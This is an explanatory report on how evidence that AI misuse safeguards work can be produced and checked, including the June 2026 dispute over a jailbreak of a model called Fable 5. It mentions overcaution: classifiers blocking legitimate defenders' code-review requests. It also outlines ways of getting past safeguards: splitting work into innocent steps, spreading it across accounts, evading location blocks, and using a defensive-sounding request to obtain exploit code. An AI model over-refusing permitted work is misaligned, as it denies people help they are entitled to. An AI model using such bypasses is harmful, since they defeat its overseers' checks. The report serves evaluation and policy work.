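# Evidence that an AI misuse safeguard works: what developers can show and how it can be checked

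## What a misuse safeguard is and what it means for one to work

A misuse safeguard is any measure that an AI developer uses to stop people from getting seriously harmful help from a model, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers need safeguards because attackers want largely the same abilities that make a model useful to a security engineer or a virologist. In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the safeguards team of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, defines safeguards as "technical interventions" that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Identity checks and account bans also count as safeguards because they serve the same purpose.

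Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, sells a single model under two names. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anything that makes Fable safer to release must therefore come from its safeguards, and if they fail completely, Fable users have something close to Mythos.

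### One request, layer by layer

Suppose someone asks Fable for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to use against a hospital's mail server. The person may be a criminal or a tester the hospital hired to attack its systems, and both might type the same words. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that a system that judges only the content of requests will therefore refuse some legitimate ones and allow some harmful ones.

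Access controls screen the user rather than the request. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a programme for verified security workers, whose applicants must supply identity details, a description of their work and an attestation about their own security controls. Such vetting can admit a hired tester who could not be identified from the request alone. It cannot guarantee what a vetted person does afterwards, so the programme generally requires data retention as a condition of enrolment. Cruder controls, such as location blocks, can be easier to evade. Users may get round these blocks with tools that disguise where they are, according to *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Verification can also be too slow. When US export controls forced Anthropic to bar foreign nationals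 from Fable 5 in June 2026, the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anyone can open a Fable account, so the request for the exploit reaches the model. The model may decline, because its developer trained it on examples of requests to refuse. This training works against many blunt requests, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that it changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying ability in place. Unusual prompting can still bring out that ability, and where users can train the model, further training can undo the refusals.

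Classifiers are smaller AI systems that work separately from the model's own judgement. They read requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and flag or block what looks harmful. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes two stages for cybersecurity. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity and needs little computing, screens all traffic and passes on whatever it flags as cyber-related. The probe's verdict and that of a separate language model then together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Most traffic never reaches the language model, which needs more computing than the probe. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that an earlier system of this kind needed about 1% extra computing.

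Somebody still has to decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

- prohibited uses, such as building ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, which includes exploit development and hired attacks on a client's systems;
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools already find;
- benign work, such as debugging and patching.

Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block the first two classes, which means blocking the hospital's tester as well as the criminal. The classifiers also deliberately block a large fraction of the low-risk class. Anthropic calls these probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin. Widening it reduces false negatives (harmful content that the classifier misses) but increases false positives (harmless content that it blocks). A wider margin helps less against a project in which no single piece looks harmful.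 The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can divide malicious work into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

When the classifiers of Fable 5.2 block a request, a weaker model answers instead, either Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Claude Opus 5 for biology, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The user then gets only the help that the weaker model would give. Fable 5.1 has the same arrangement, and Anthropic argues from it that Fable 5.1 provides no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond other available tools. The argument holds as long as the classifiers fire. They fired consistently across Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, but testing a model's ability is different from trying to evade its classifiers.

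Later review covers some of what the live checks miss. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the company would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that operate across many requests. Review cannot undo an answer already given, but it can stop a long campaign early. It also depends on what the reviewers can see. For some business customers, Anthropic generally stores no inputs or outputs and keeps only the results of its safety classifiers. It lets some of these customers use Fable on those terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes another arrangement, in which the customer keeps the data and Anthropic runs the detection.

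If review confirms misuse, the developer can ban the account. A ban stops that account, and a determined person will try to open another.

Developers stack these layers because none is reliable alone. Stacking helps less when the layers fail together. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten and their misses are independent, one request in a thousand gets through all three, but one in ten gets through if the same trick defeats every layer.

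### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only responses within the safety margin, which are probably harmless anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, so an attacker who has found one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

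Whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on the definition. Three weeks before publishing that scheme, Anthropic described a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (software wrapped around a model) that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". A technique that bypassed all the cybersecurity safeguards but left the biology safeguards intact would be universal under the later definition but arguably not under the earlier one. A claim that no universal jailbreak was found therefore means little unless the developer says which definition it is using.

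People can disagree about what counts as a "jailbreak". After a researcher published an apparent break of Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that it was not a jailbreak because it got past the model's conversational refusals but left the separate classifiers running. On this view, a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. That test is sensible if the concern is serious harm, but it also means the company has fewer jailbreaks to report.

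Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, even though the model would have done the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

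A narrow jailbreak can also be an early stage of a broader one. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* reports that UK AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5 and within a few hours had a jailbreak that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, it had extended the technique to malicious tasks with several steps. UK AISI did not get the model to carry out a long attack from start to finish. It cautioned that the testing window was compressed and that these times do not measure how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models.

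### What a claim has to name

A safeguard that works against an hour of attack may therefore fail after a week. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, preferably with the threat actors they have in mind and their assumptions. Anthropic has done this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of its internal standards required safeguards that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model, which is vague. The company made this more specific by requiring itself to identify the most likely ways AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It assumed that attackers would need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

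A testable claim that a safeguard works specifies five things. The first is the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent. "Cyber misuse" is too broad, because it covers both a working exploit and a paragraph of textbook knowledge.

Whether a safeguard works also depends on who the attacker is. Anthropic distinguishes models that could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon from models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. A safeguard that stops a novice may barely delay a specialist, who needs only a missing detail, or a state, which can pay a team to look for jailbreaks full time.

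The deployment configuration is the combination of model version, safeguards, settings and access route that users reach. It can affect how often a model responds harmfully. In Anthropic's tests of single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time through the API (the route by which programmers connect their software to the model) with no system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). On the claude.ai website, with Anthropic's system prompt, the figure was 99.53%. Both tests used the same model with the classifiers off, but the API configuration failed about eleven times as often.

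Effort means hours, money, skill and the number of attempts. A bad actor may put much more effort into causing harm with a model than the developer's own staff do. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it naive to argue that outsiders cannot cause harm with a model if the staff cannot.

A claim that a safeguard works should state the period it covers, which is easy to forget. A test result from June may not hold in November, because new jailbreaks appear, developers retune their classifiers, and attackers get better tools. The AI Security Institute therefore asks for a plan for regular reassessment alongside the test results.

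A recent claim shows what these parts do. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. The company says that the safeguards are as robust as before, Pogorelec reports. Perhaps they are. But blocks fall when a classifier stops catching harmless requests, and they also fall when it stops catching harmful ones. The count cannot separate the two, and "as robust" names no attacker, effort or period. A testable version might read as follows, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

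> Teams of security professionals with 100 hours each, using the public API at default settings, will get working exploits from Fable 5.2 on at most two more of 50 set tasks than equally skilled teams get from Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8, the fallback model, cannot complete any of the 50 tasks alone. Independent testers will repeat the comparison every month until February 2027, testing the safeguards in place at the time.

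A test could show that this claim is false. The claim specifies in advance how large a difference counts, so nobody can later dismiss a bad result as noise. Excluding the tasks that Opus 4.8 can do makes the test measure uplift. The wording makes clear that the claim does not cover biology, the claude.ai website or a state with a year to work.

### Why a developer's word counts for less

A regulator has reason to discount such a claim from a developer, even without suspecting anyone of lying. The developer knows far more about the system than the regulator does. It also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. Developers also benefit from favourable findings, because an unfavourable one can delay a release or lead to a product's withdrawal from the market, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026.

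Honest judgement calls can lean the same way. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm under contract to Anthropic, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in all 11 Fable 5.1 had supplied only material that its policy allows. In four of the sessions, the testers got a working exploit after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help, which would make the four exploits unimportant, but it presents this as an expectation, not a measurement. Its reading may well be right, and it deserves some credit for publishing the 11 reports, but Anthropic decided what counted as a break and also had the most to lose from one.

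Evidence that a safeguard works is credible if a developer with a weak safeguard would find it hard to produce. Suppose a regulator thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be strong or weak. If 95% of developers with strong safeguards would announce that theirs is robust, and so would 90% of those with weak ones, the announcement raises the regulator's confidence that the safeguard is strong from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose an independent team, with ample time and freedom to publish, would fail to break 80% of strong safeguards and 10% of weak ones. If that team fails to break the safeguard, the regulator's confidence rises from 50% to 89%. The team's failure is stronger evidence because the two rates are much further apart, and polishing a report does not widen that gap.

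Shah and colleagues propose making it harder for safeguards to pass testing. Because a real attacker might spend more effort than the red team (the people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses), they would give the red team full knowledge of the defences or loosen the safeguards' thresholds. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the defences, so that the two do not share blind spots.

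Five questions help readers judge how hard a piece of evidence would be to fake or to get by luck. They apply both to a single test score and to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low.

1. Does the measure track harm? A working exploit is close to the harm in question. A count of blocked requests is a long way from it.
2. What does it leave out? The 94.67% and 99.53% figures above describe the model without its classifiers, and each describes a single request and not a long conversation.
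3. How hard did anyone try to break it? The answer should give hours, skill, number of attempts and what the attackers knew about the defences.
4. Who chose what to report? A developer that runs ten tests and publishes the best three can mislead without a single false number.
5. Can an outsider repeat it? That takes access to the same configuration, the same tasks and the same rules for scoring. Nobody outside Anthropic can recount the 55% fall in blocks, because the count comes from use of the company's own products.

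## The Fable 5 dispute of June 2026: what Anthropic showed the US government

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government put export controls on the model after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took it offline. Before the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had to persuade officials that its safeguards were good enough. It relied on a comparison with weaker models, a new classifier and tests by government researchers.

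### From release to withdrawal

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it said the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A person close to Anthropic said the company had tested the model with the government before release and received its approval, according to the Miami Herald.

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that same week found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the finding reached the government. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak that day, but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all companies' frontier models. Amazon has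 invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate a flaw in Fable 5. This makes it more believable that the technique worked, but doesn't show how dangerous the results were.

The next day, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Fable or Mythos, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review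 and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reports.

The two sides describe that Friday differently. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said that the administration had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a series of tense calls between officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The two sides did talk, but it remains unclear when they started and how much Anthropic knew about what it had to fix.

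According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Amodei refused the government's demand and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's handling of the problem. Herrera and Nolan's source said Anthropic argued on the calls that the jailbreak was simple and that other models gave the same results. Officials may well have heard that argument as a refusal.

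They also disagree about how much evidence the government produced. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS also writes that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, whereas Anthropic understood that they had heard of only one.

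The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. If these reports are right, part of the government's concern was who had access to Mythos, which no test of Fable 5's classifiers could have addressed.

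### How the controls came off

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite suggest that one reason was that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently provide this, and many security experts agree. Testing couldn't prove that guardrails meet this standard either, because a red team that finds no bypass shows only that this team couldn't find one. By June 18 the two sides were reportedly discussing a more practical joint framework for judging when a jailbreak poses a serious danger.

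On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users by name.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He cited an evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that goods reach people who should not have them, so the evaluation may have covered much more than the strength of a classifier. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to work with the government on protocols for current and future models and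 to report malicious activity, according to Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw the letter. He reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Because the decision rested partly on these promises, it is weak evidence that officials judged the safeguards sufficient on their own.

### What the Amazon researchers had found

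Anthropic showed the research paper privately to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling software flaws who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She was apparently the only outside expert to have read it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. The researchers then made a request that any defender might make and, after several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test patches.

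Moussouris does not consider this a guardrail bypass. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but judged that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Her view deserves weight because she knows the field and saw the evidence. However, Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive work.

Anthropic itself later gave a less innocent description, writing on June 30 that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit one. She and the company may be describing the same file. A script that checks whether a patch works often has to trigger the flaw, so an official can call a defender's test an exploit.

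Tests that use known and planted flaws are easy to score because the researchers know what the model should find. But they are poor evidence of whether Fable 5 would find serious flaws that nobody knows about, which would be far more dangerous. According to CyberScoop, experts who opposed the order said the research had not shown anyone reaching dangerous new capabilities. They were right, but research using known and planted flaws could hardly have shown whether anyone had.

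### The comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's main argument was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. On June 12 it named one rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as equally capable, and said that other public models found the flaws without any bypass. By June 30 it reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it named could also write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

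If these results are accurate, the outputs in the Amazon report gave attackers no uplift, because anyone could have got them from models already on sale. Amazon's researchers, not Anthropic, chose the targets for the comparison, which is a strength that many developers' tests lack.

The comparison is much weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because a task that all eight models can do does not show the limits of Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in the report.

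A better test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so Mythos 5's score shows roughly what Fable 5 could do without its cyber safeguards. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 30 of 40 tasks and Opus 4.8 solves none. If the technique lets Fable 5 solve 28, the jailbreak is serious, however trivial the original examples were. If Fable 5 solves none, Anthropic's claim holds for tasks of that kind.

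Anthropic also did not report how many attempts each model had or how much its prompts revealed about the flaws. The phrase "could identify" applies both to a model that spots a flaw unaided on the first try and to one that spots it once in fifty tries after a hint about where to look, and that difference would matter to an attacker.

### A classifier for one technique

Although Anthropic considered the bypass minor, it worked with the government to train a new classifier against it. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

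When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic lists Opus 4.8 among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If this comparison is right, users who trigger the classifier can probably still get the results that alarmed the government from Opus 4.8. The classifier would then add protection only on harder tasks, where Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8, and Anthropic published no figures for those tasks.

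The 99% figure is also weak evidence about other jailbreaks. A classifier learns from examples to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. As CNAS explains, no model generalises perfectly from its training data, so attackers can always look for requests that it misclassifies. Training it on new examples of one technique corrects its errors on similar requests but may leave its other errors in place. Anthropic could truthfully report the same 99% whether Fable 5 had no other working jailbreaks or fifty. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reporting flaws in AI systems, says it already had eleven before the shutdown.

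Nearly any competent developer could train a classifier to catch a technique it already knows, so blocking that technique doesn't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones. Blocking new variations written by people who had not seen the classifier's training data would be stronger evidence. Anthropic has not said whether its figure includes such variations, or how many cases it tested. Even for the original technique, a block rate per attempt overstates the protection against someone who keeps trying.

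Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris predicted in June that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, because the researchers' requests were defensive. In July, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders. A developer could block this technique 99% of the time by refusing nearly every request to repair code, so the figure is of little use without the false positive rate.

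### What CAISI is supposed to have said

Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment could have been the best evidence in the case, because CAISI has technical staff, sells no product, and belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls and had no obvious wish to praise Anthropic.

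The public has only Anthropic's one-sentence description, which doesn't include a block rate, the hours of testing, what the testers knew or how success was defined. According to that description, CAISI rated both the old and the new safeguards highly. If so, its verdict does not show that the new classifier was much of an improvement, and it makes the original order harder to justify.

CAISI itself seems to have made no public statement. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, lists news of the centre's work on several Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but nothing on Fable 5. The centre has since changed its name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and still leads unclassified evaluations of AI risks such as cyberattacks.

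Anthropic's sentence is probably more reliable than ordinary praise of its own product, because it would have been reckless, on the day the controls ended, to misquote the department that had just shut down its two best models. The sentence is therefore a reason to believe that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought well of them, but outsiders still can't tell from it whether the safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker who had a month to work on them.

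### Scoring a jailbreak

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Shortly after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five bands are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below.

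Anthropic names the four axes and explains how to score them.

- **Capability gain** over existing tools gets the top score of 4 for expert-level output, or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth** covers distinct targets and types of attack as well as tasks. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
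- **Ease of weaponisation** depends on how much effort and skill with language models an attack takes. Skill in hacking counts under capability gain.
- **Discoverability** gets the full score for a public technique, and zero for one that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

The scorer adds the four numbers to get a provisional band, and SecurityBrief UK notes that the highest totals fall in CJS-4. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Reviewers may later raise the provisional band but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is in sight, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with other open findings.

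To score Anthropic's Log4Shell example on each axis, suppose that a jailbreak leads a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can. Capability gain is then high. Suppose also that the technique finds nothing else and that its discoverer tells only the developer. Breadth and discoverability are then both zero, so the total depends only on capability gain and ease of weaponisation. That total could be too low for a flaw that affected software used all over the world. Reviewers could correct this by raising the band. Anthropic gives nearly this case as a reason to do so: a novel critical flaw in widely deployed software, even if the technique that found it is narrow.

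Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, even if the technique were public and worked on the first try.

The Amazon report's rating would also have depended on capability gain. On Anthropic's evidence that gain was zero, which makes the report CJS-0. Officials believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, which implies a capability score of at least one. Once that score is above zero, the other axes count too. Moussouris thought the technique was easy, and the press had described it by June 15, so discoverability would get the full score. A one-point disagreement about capability gain could therefore change the overall score by much more.

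The rule against lowering a band stops a developer from downgrading a finding after scoring. It doesn't correct a capability gain score that was too low from the start, and a developer has more reason to keep that score at zero than any other.

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on June 26, before Anthropic published its draft in full. The two schemes overlap, but not completely.

| What a scorer asks | Anthropic | CNAS |
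|---|---|---|
| How much harm does it add? | Capability gain over existing tools | Unlocks: how dangerous the content is, and whether attackers could get it elsewhere |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one domain or across several |
| How long a task does it work on? | No separate axis | Depth: one exchange, a conversation or a long autonomous task |
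| How much skill does an attack take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Who can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition. A jailbreak that gets one answer about a flaw could score the same for breadth as one that keeps working through an entire attack, though an attacker would much prefer the second. But CNAS offers no formula for combining its four axes and no rule for ending the assessment early, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree on the response.

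### Which models to compare with

It makes sense in principle to compare the help a jailbreak gets from Fable 5 with the help weaker models give. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents no attacks and takes a good tool away from defenders. Counting policy violations would not show this, because a textbook exercise and a new weapon would each count as one violation.

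Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the search for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so the classifiers have less to block as those models improve. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. A jailbreak that lets attackers do something Kimi K3 cannot do provides a capability gain today, but may provide none once a later model catches up. A severity score should therefore include a date and a list of the models the scorer used as a baseline.

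If every developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest releases, each release may add little harm while the total keeps rising, without anyone deciding that the total is acceptable. A model that is no worse than existing ones can also still be harmful. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a Claude model weaker than Fable to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. He gave this example while arguing against the export controls.

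The severity score also depends on which models are used for comparison. Five of the eight that reproduced the exploit demonstration were Anthropic's own. Comparing against them is legitimate, since attackers can use them, but it means that a developer that sells older models with weak safeguards lowers the severity score of any jailbreak on its newest one. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak works on and treats a higher number as worse. A technique that gets the same dangerous help out of ten widely available models could therefore look severe on 0DIN's scale and trivial on Anthropic's. Anthropic's scale measures what one more weak model adds to the problem, which is mostly what a government needs to know when deciding whether to pull a single product. To decide how urgently hospitals and banks should improve their defences, it needs 0DIN's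 measure of the whole problem.

CNAS proposes moving the comparison from the developer to a standing process under CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models across the industry. The developer would no longer choose the models, and the variants would show whether a fix covers more than the reported technique. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. In its June 30 post, it promised government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and said it would share the safeguards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks so that others could test them independently.

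Anthropic asked for comments on its draft scale and opened a programme through which researchers can submit Fable 5 jailbreaks. It also proposed using the scale to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak, starting preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class. As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised version, and no developer and government seem to have publicly used a CJS score to settle a disagreement.

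## Refusal rates

A refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. It is easy to measure, because a developer can send a model thousands of requests overnight and have a second model grade the answers. But the rate for the same model can vary a great deal depending on how testers choose the requests, run the model, grade the responses and report the result.

### Choosing the requests and running the model

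A refusal rate means little unless a safe model ought to decline the requests in the test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts that another research team had based on AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activity, answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model tested on prompts like these loses marks for giving reasonable answers.

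It helps to have experts review the test requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI, compares several companies' safeguards. Two outside specialists rated each of 180 technical requests on whether it made scientific sense, whether answering it would do harm beyond ordinary dual use, and whether an attacker could make it sound innocent without changing its content. The specialists still partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

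The tester also has to settle which configuration to run, a choice that made a large difference to Fable 5.1's scores.

The number of tries per request matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries at each, while an older method succeeded on 31% with a single try, using its final prompt. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent tries will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

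### Grading the responses

Early studies counted an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a stock refusal phrase, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. This method can count an attack as successful when the response opens with "Sure, here's how" but contains nothing useful. It can also miss a successful attack when the response opens with an apology and then gives the attacker everything they asked for.

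Timm and colleagues therefore told their human labellers to judge the whole response. To count as a break, it had to be specific enough to act on and serve the attacker's actual goal, so working instructions for some other crime did not qualify. They did not check whether the instructions were accurate, so some of the breaks may have been useless in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used a looser rule, under which malicious code that would not run still counted as harmful if the model had tried to comply. The looser rule suits a developer testing whether refusal training held, but a government worried about attacks needs the stricter one because useless compliance does not help an attacker.

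Most graders are now language models, and comparisons with human graders have produced very different results. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts labelled 700 randomly chosen responses. They agreed with each other 93% of the time and with three model graders between 89% and 97% of the time. But *A Coin Flip for Safety*, using 6,642 human labels, concludes that model graders do only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks.

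Much of the gap probably comes from which responses people labelled. In the second study, the labellers saw only responses that an automated grader had flagged as harmful, and the researchers then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless ones. This removed the easy cases, such as plain refusals, that a random sample usually includes. A grader can be right on more than 90% of all responses and still be nearly useless on the few that determine the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the harmful help sought.

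Mu compared six graders on two sets of responses that people had labelled. On a set of 330 that excluded outright refusals, one widely used grader agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the breaks it reported were real. Those figures imply that it flagged 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 of the 73 real breaks. Because the errors partly cancelled, it would have reported a success rate of 26%, close to the true 22%. The best grader, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed with people 95.2% of the time.

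Graders err in different directions. In the tests for *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini made this mistake much less often but agreed with people less overall, presumably because it missed more harmful answers.

Timm and colleagues tested their own grader on 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses that were not breaks and missed 23.6% of those that were. These error rates may be slightly too low because the team relabelled only the responses on which the grader and the human disagreed. This could remove disagreements but could not reveal errors that both had made.

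Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors on the reported rate:

> reported rate = (share of real breaks caught × true rate) + (share of non-breaks wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

With the FAR.AI grader's error rates, it gives these results:

| True attack success rate | Rate the grader would report |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 0.5% | 2.7% |

The same grader makes a weak safeguard look better than it is and a very strong one look about five times worse. Its errors can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A regulator should therefore ask for the grader's two error rates on the model under test, because overall accuracy doesn't show this difference.

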